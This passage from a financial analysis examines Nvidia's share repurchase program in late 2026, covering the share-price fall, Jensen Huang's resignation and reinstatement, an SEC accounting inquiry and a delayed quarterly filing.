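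A company's actual purchases can also do worse than its announcements. *The Cost of Financial Flexibility* (Bonaimé, Hankins and Jordan, 2016) compared companies' repurchases with a hypothetical plan that spread the money evenly over time. The actual purchases earned about 2 percentage points less per year. Companies tend to buy most when they have plenty of cash, which is often when their shares are expensive.

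This is a serious risk for Nvidia because its cash flow and share price both depend on demand for AI. A steady schedule would protect Nvidia from buying mainly near a peak, but the company would also have to keep buying in a slump, when it might need the cash for suppliers.

### The fall in the share price

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, then fell for seven weeks in a row, their longest losing streak since 2008, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). Huang resigned on November 12, in the sixth of those weeks.

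The first part of the fall came during a wider retreat from AI stocks, with technology stocks falling sharply on November 5. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed that day's losses to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

MarketWatch calculated that Nvidia lost $1.16 trillion of market value in the seven trading days to November 20, or about $48 a share. The total fall from the record was about $116 a share, so around three fifths of it came before the resignation. The leadership crisis may have caused more than the other two fifths, because the board had begun investigating Huang on November 8 and investors may have sold because they expected trouble. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO*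 (2026) also found the two causes hard to separate.

Nvidia's shares fell by about a third between late September and November 27, but much of that decline was common to the industry. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The comparison is imperfect, because Nvidia is part of the index and bad news about it probably hurt other chipmakers.

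The results on November 17 didn't stop the selling. Revenue was 6% above analysts' forecasts, and adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share, compared with an estimate of $2.47, according to EconoTimes.

Early reports of how the share price then moved seem to conflict. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reported that the shares were down 3.7% on November 20. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary, reported that they fell about 13%, to $127.16, after the earnings announcement.

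The two figures probably come from different times on the same day. EconoTimes published its article late that morning, New York time. In the afternoon, Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting, and the shares fell further. The $127.16 price is 48% below the 52-week high of $243.37. *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026) gives the same decline for the November 20 close. Most of the 13% drop therefore seems to have followed the accounting news rather than the results three days earlier.

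By then, the shares cost 15 times the past year's earnings, the lowest multiple since at least 2014. The multiple of expected earnings fell just as sharply. In the next table, expected earnings are the share price divided by that multiple. The November prices are partly estimated from yearly returns and market value.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Forward earnings multiple | Expected earnings per share |
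|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | About $225 | 16.5 | $13.60 |
| November 10–11 | About $168 | 12.1 | About $14 |
| November 20–21 | $127 to $133 | 9.3 | About $14 |

Zaidi (2026) reported the 12.1 multiple in *Nvidia's stock selloff* and noted that it was the lowest since October 2012. AiSeek repeated the 9.3 multiple from CNBC. AMD's multiple was then about 29.

Analysts' profit forecasts hardly changed while the share price fell more than 40%. Investors were paying much less for each dollar of expected profit, either because they no longer believed the forecasts or because they saw more risk in owning the company. Analysts often lower their forecasts only after a company lowers its own, and Nvidia had just raised its forecast for fiscal 2028.

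This made repurchases more attractive to anyone who trusted the forecasts. Skeptics thought that spending $45 billion a quarter on shares seemed likely to use up cash just before Nvidia needed it.

### How the change of chief executive affected the program

Huang's resignation didn't cancel the authorization, since only the board, which had approved it, could withdraw it. Kress, who served as interim chief executive for 11 days, was chief financial officer when the program began and kept that role afterward.

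Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported that the board reinstated Huang on November 23. According to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), the board's chair had said days earlier that it didn't intend to bring him back. NVIDIA's announcement of his return didn't mention repurchases.

In November and early December, management expressed support for the program but made no new promise to spend the whole balance by January 2028. Nvidia mentioned the September increase again in its third-quarter results and gave the remaining balance, according to Xinhua. On the earnings call, Kress called shareholder returns a top priority, and on December 1 she told investors that the company's plans were intact. These statements make it unlikely that Nvidia had quietly dropped the program.

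Nvidia also said it would be more selective about financing AI companies, according to AiSeek. If Nvidia does this, it will have more cash for repurchases, and critics of its stakes in customers will have one less reason to worry.

Analysts became somewhat less negative after Huang returned. Egor Tolmachev of Freedom Capital Markets told EconoTimes that his return removed a leadership risk, but expected the share price to remain volatile and below October's high while the board's investigation continued. Another analyst, Damir Tokic, raised a recommendation from "sell" to "hold" because of Nvidia's growth, but remained cautious because of the unresolved investigations. Neither view depended much on the repurchases.

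### The accounting inquiry and the late filing

News of an SEC inquiry was already circulating when the third-quarter results came out, which Bomey (2026) covered under the headline *Nvidia posts strong earnings amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe*. Reuters reported on November 20 that the inquiry concerned accounting practices, though an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. When it reinstated Huang, NVIDIA said it would cooperate with "ongoing government investigations and inquiries", without naming the SEC.

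On December 4, Nvidia said it would file its third-quarter report late because of the board's investigation and a material weakness in its internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw that might keep a company from preventing or catching a significant error in its accounts. It was Nvidia's first missed quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), an article produced with AI tools. The shares fell 7.8% that day, to almost 45% below their record.

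Nvidia said the material weakness in its controls hadn't caused any misstatement in its earlier accounts. But it withdrew its conclusion that those controls had been effective in fiscal 2026, and said investors should no longer rely on its auditor's report on them. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes about corporate accounting, told MarketWatch that the weakness was expected (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026).

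Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought the delay was most likely due to new disclosures that Nvidia had to add after Huang testified in Congress. In that case, Luria said, the delay wouldn't be material. Investors would be more concerned if Nvidia had to restate past results, which could also change its outlook.

A restatement would matter most to the repurchase program if it affected revenue or receivables, because the forecasts of future cash depend on them. The amounts already spent on shares are easier to verify because they can be checked against bank payments and the number of shares outstanding. Under SEC rules, the report would still count as on time if Nvidia filed it by December 9.

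The investigations could slow repurchases even if the accounts are correct. Nvidia may well have known important undisclosed facts in late November and early December, which would have ruled out discretionary purchases. Without a prearranged trading plan, it might have had to stop buying when its shares were cheapest relative to expected earnings.

Borrowing could become more expensive too. In late November, S&P Global Ratings said it might downgrade Nvidia because Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in management and board oversight, according to Inquisitr. A downgrade would make borrowing a less attractive way to keep buying shares through a quarter of weak cash flow, but it wouldn't prevent Nvidia from completing the program, because the company had little debt for its size.
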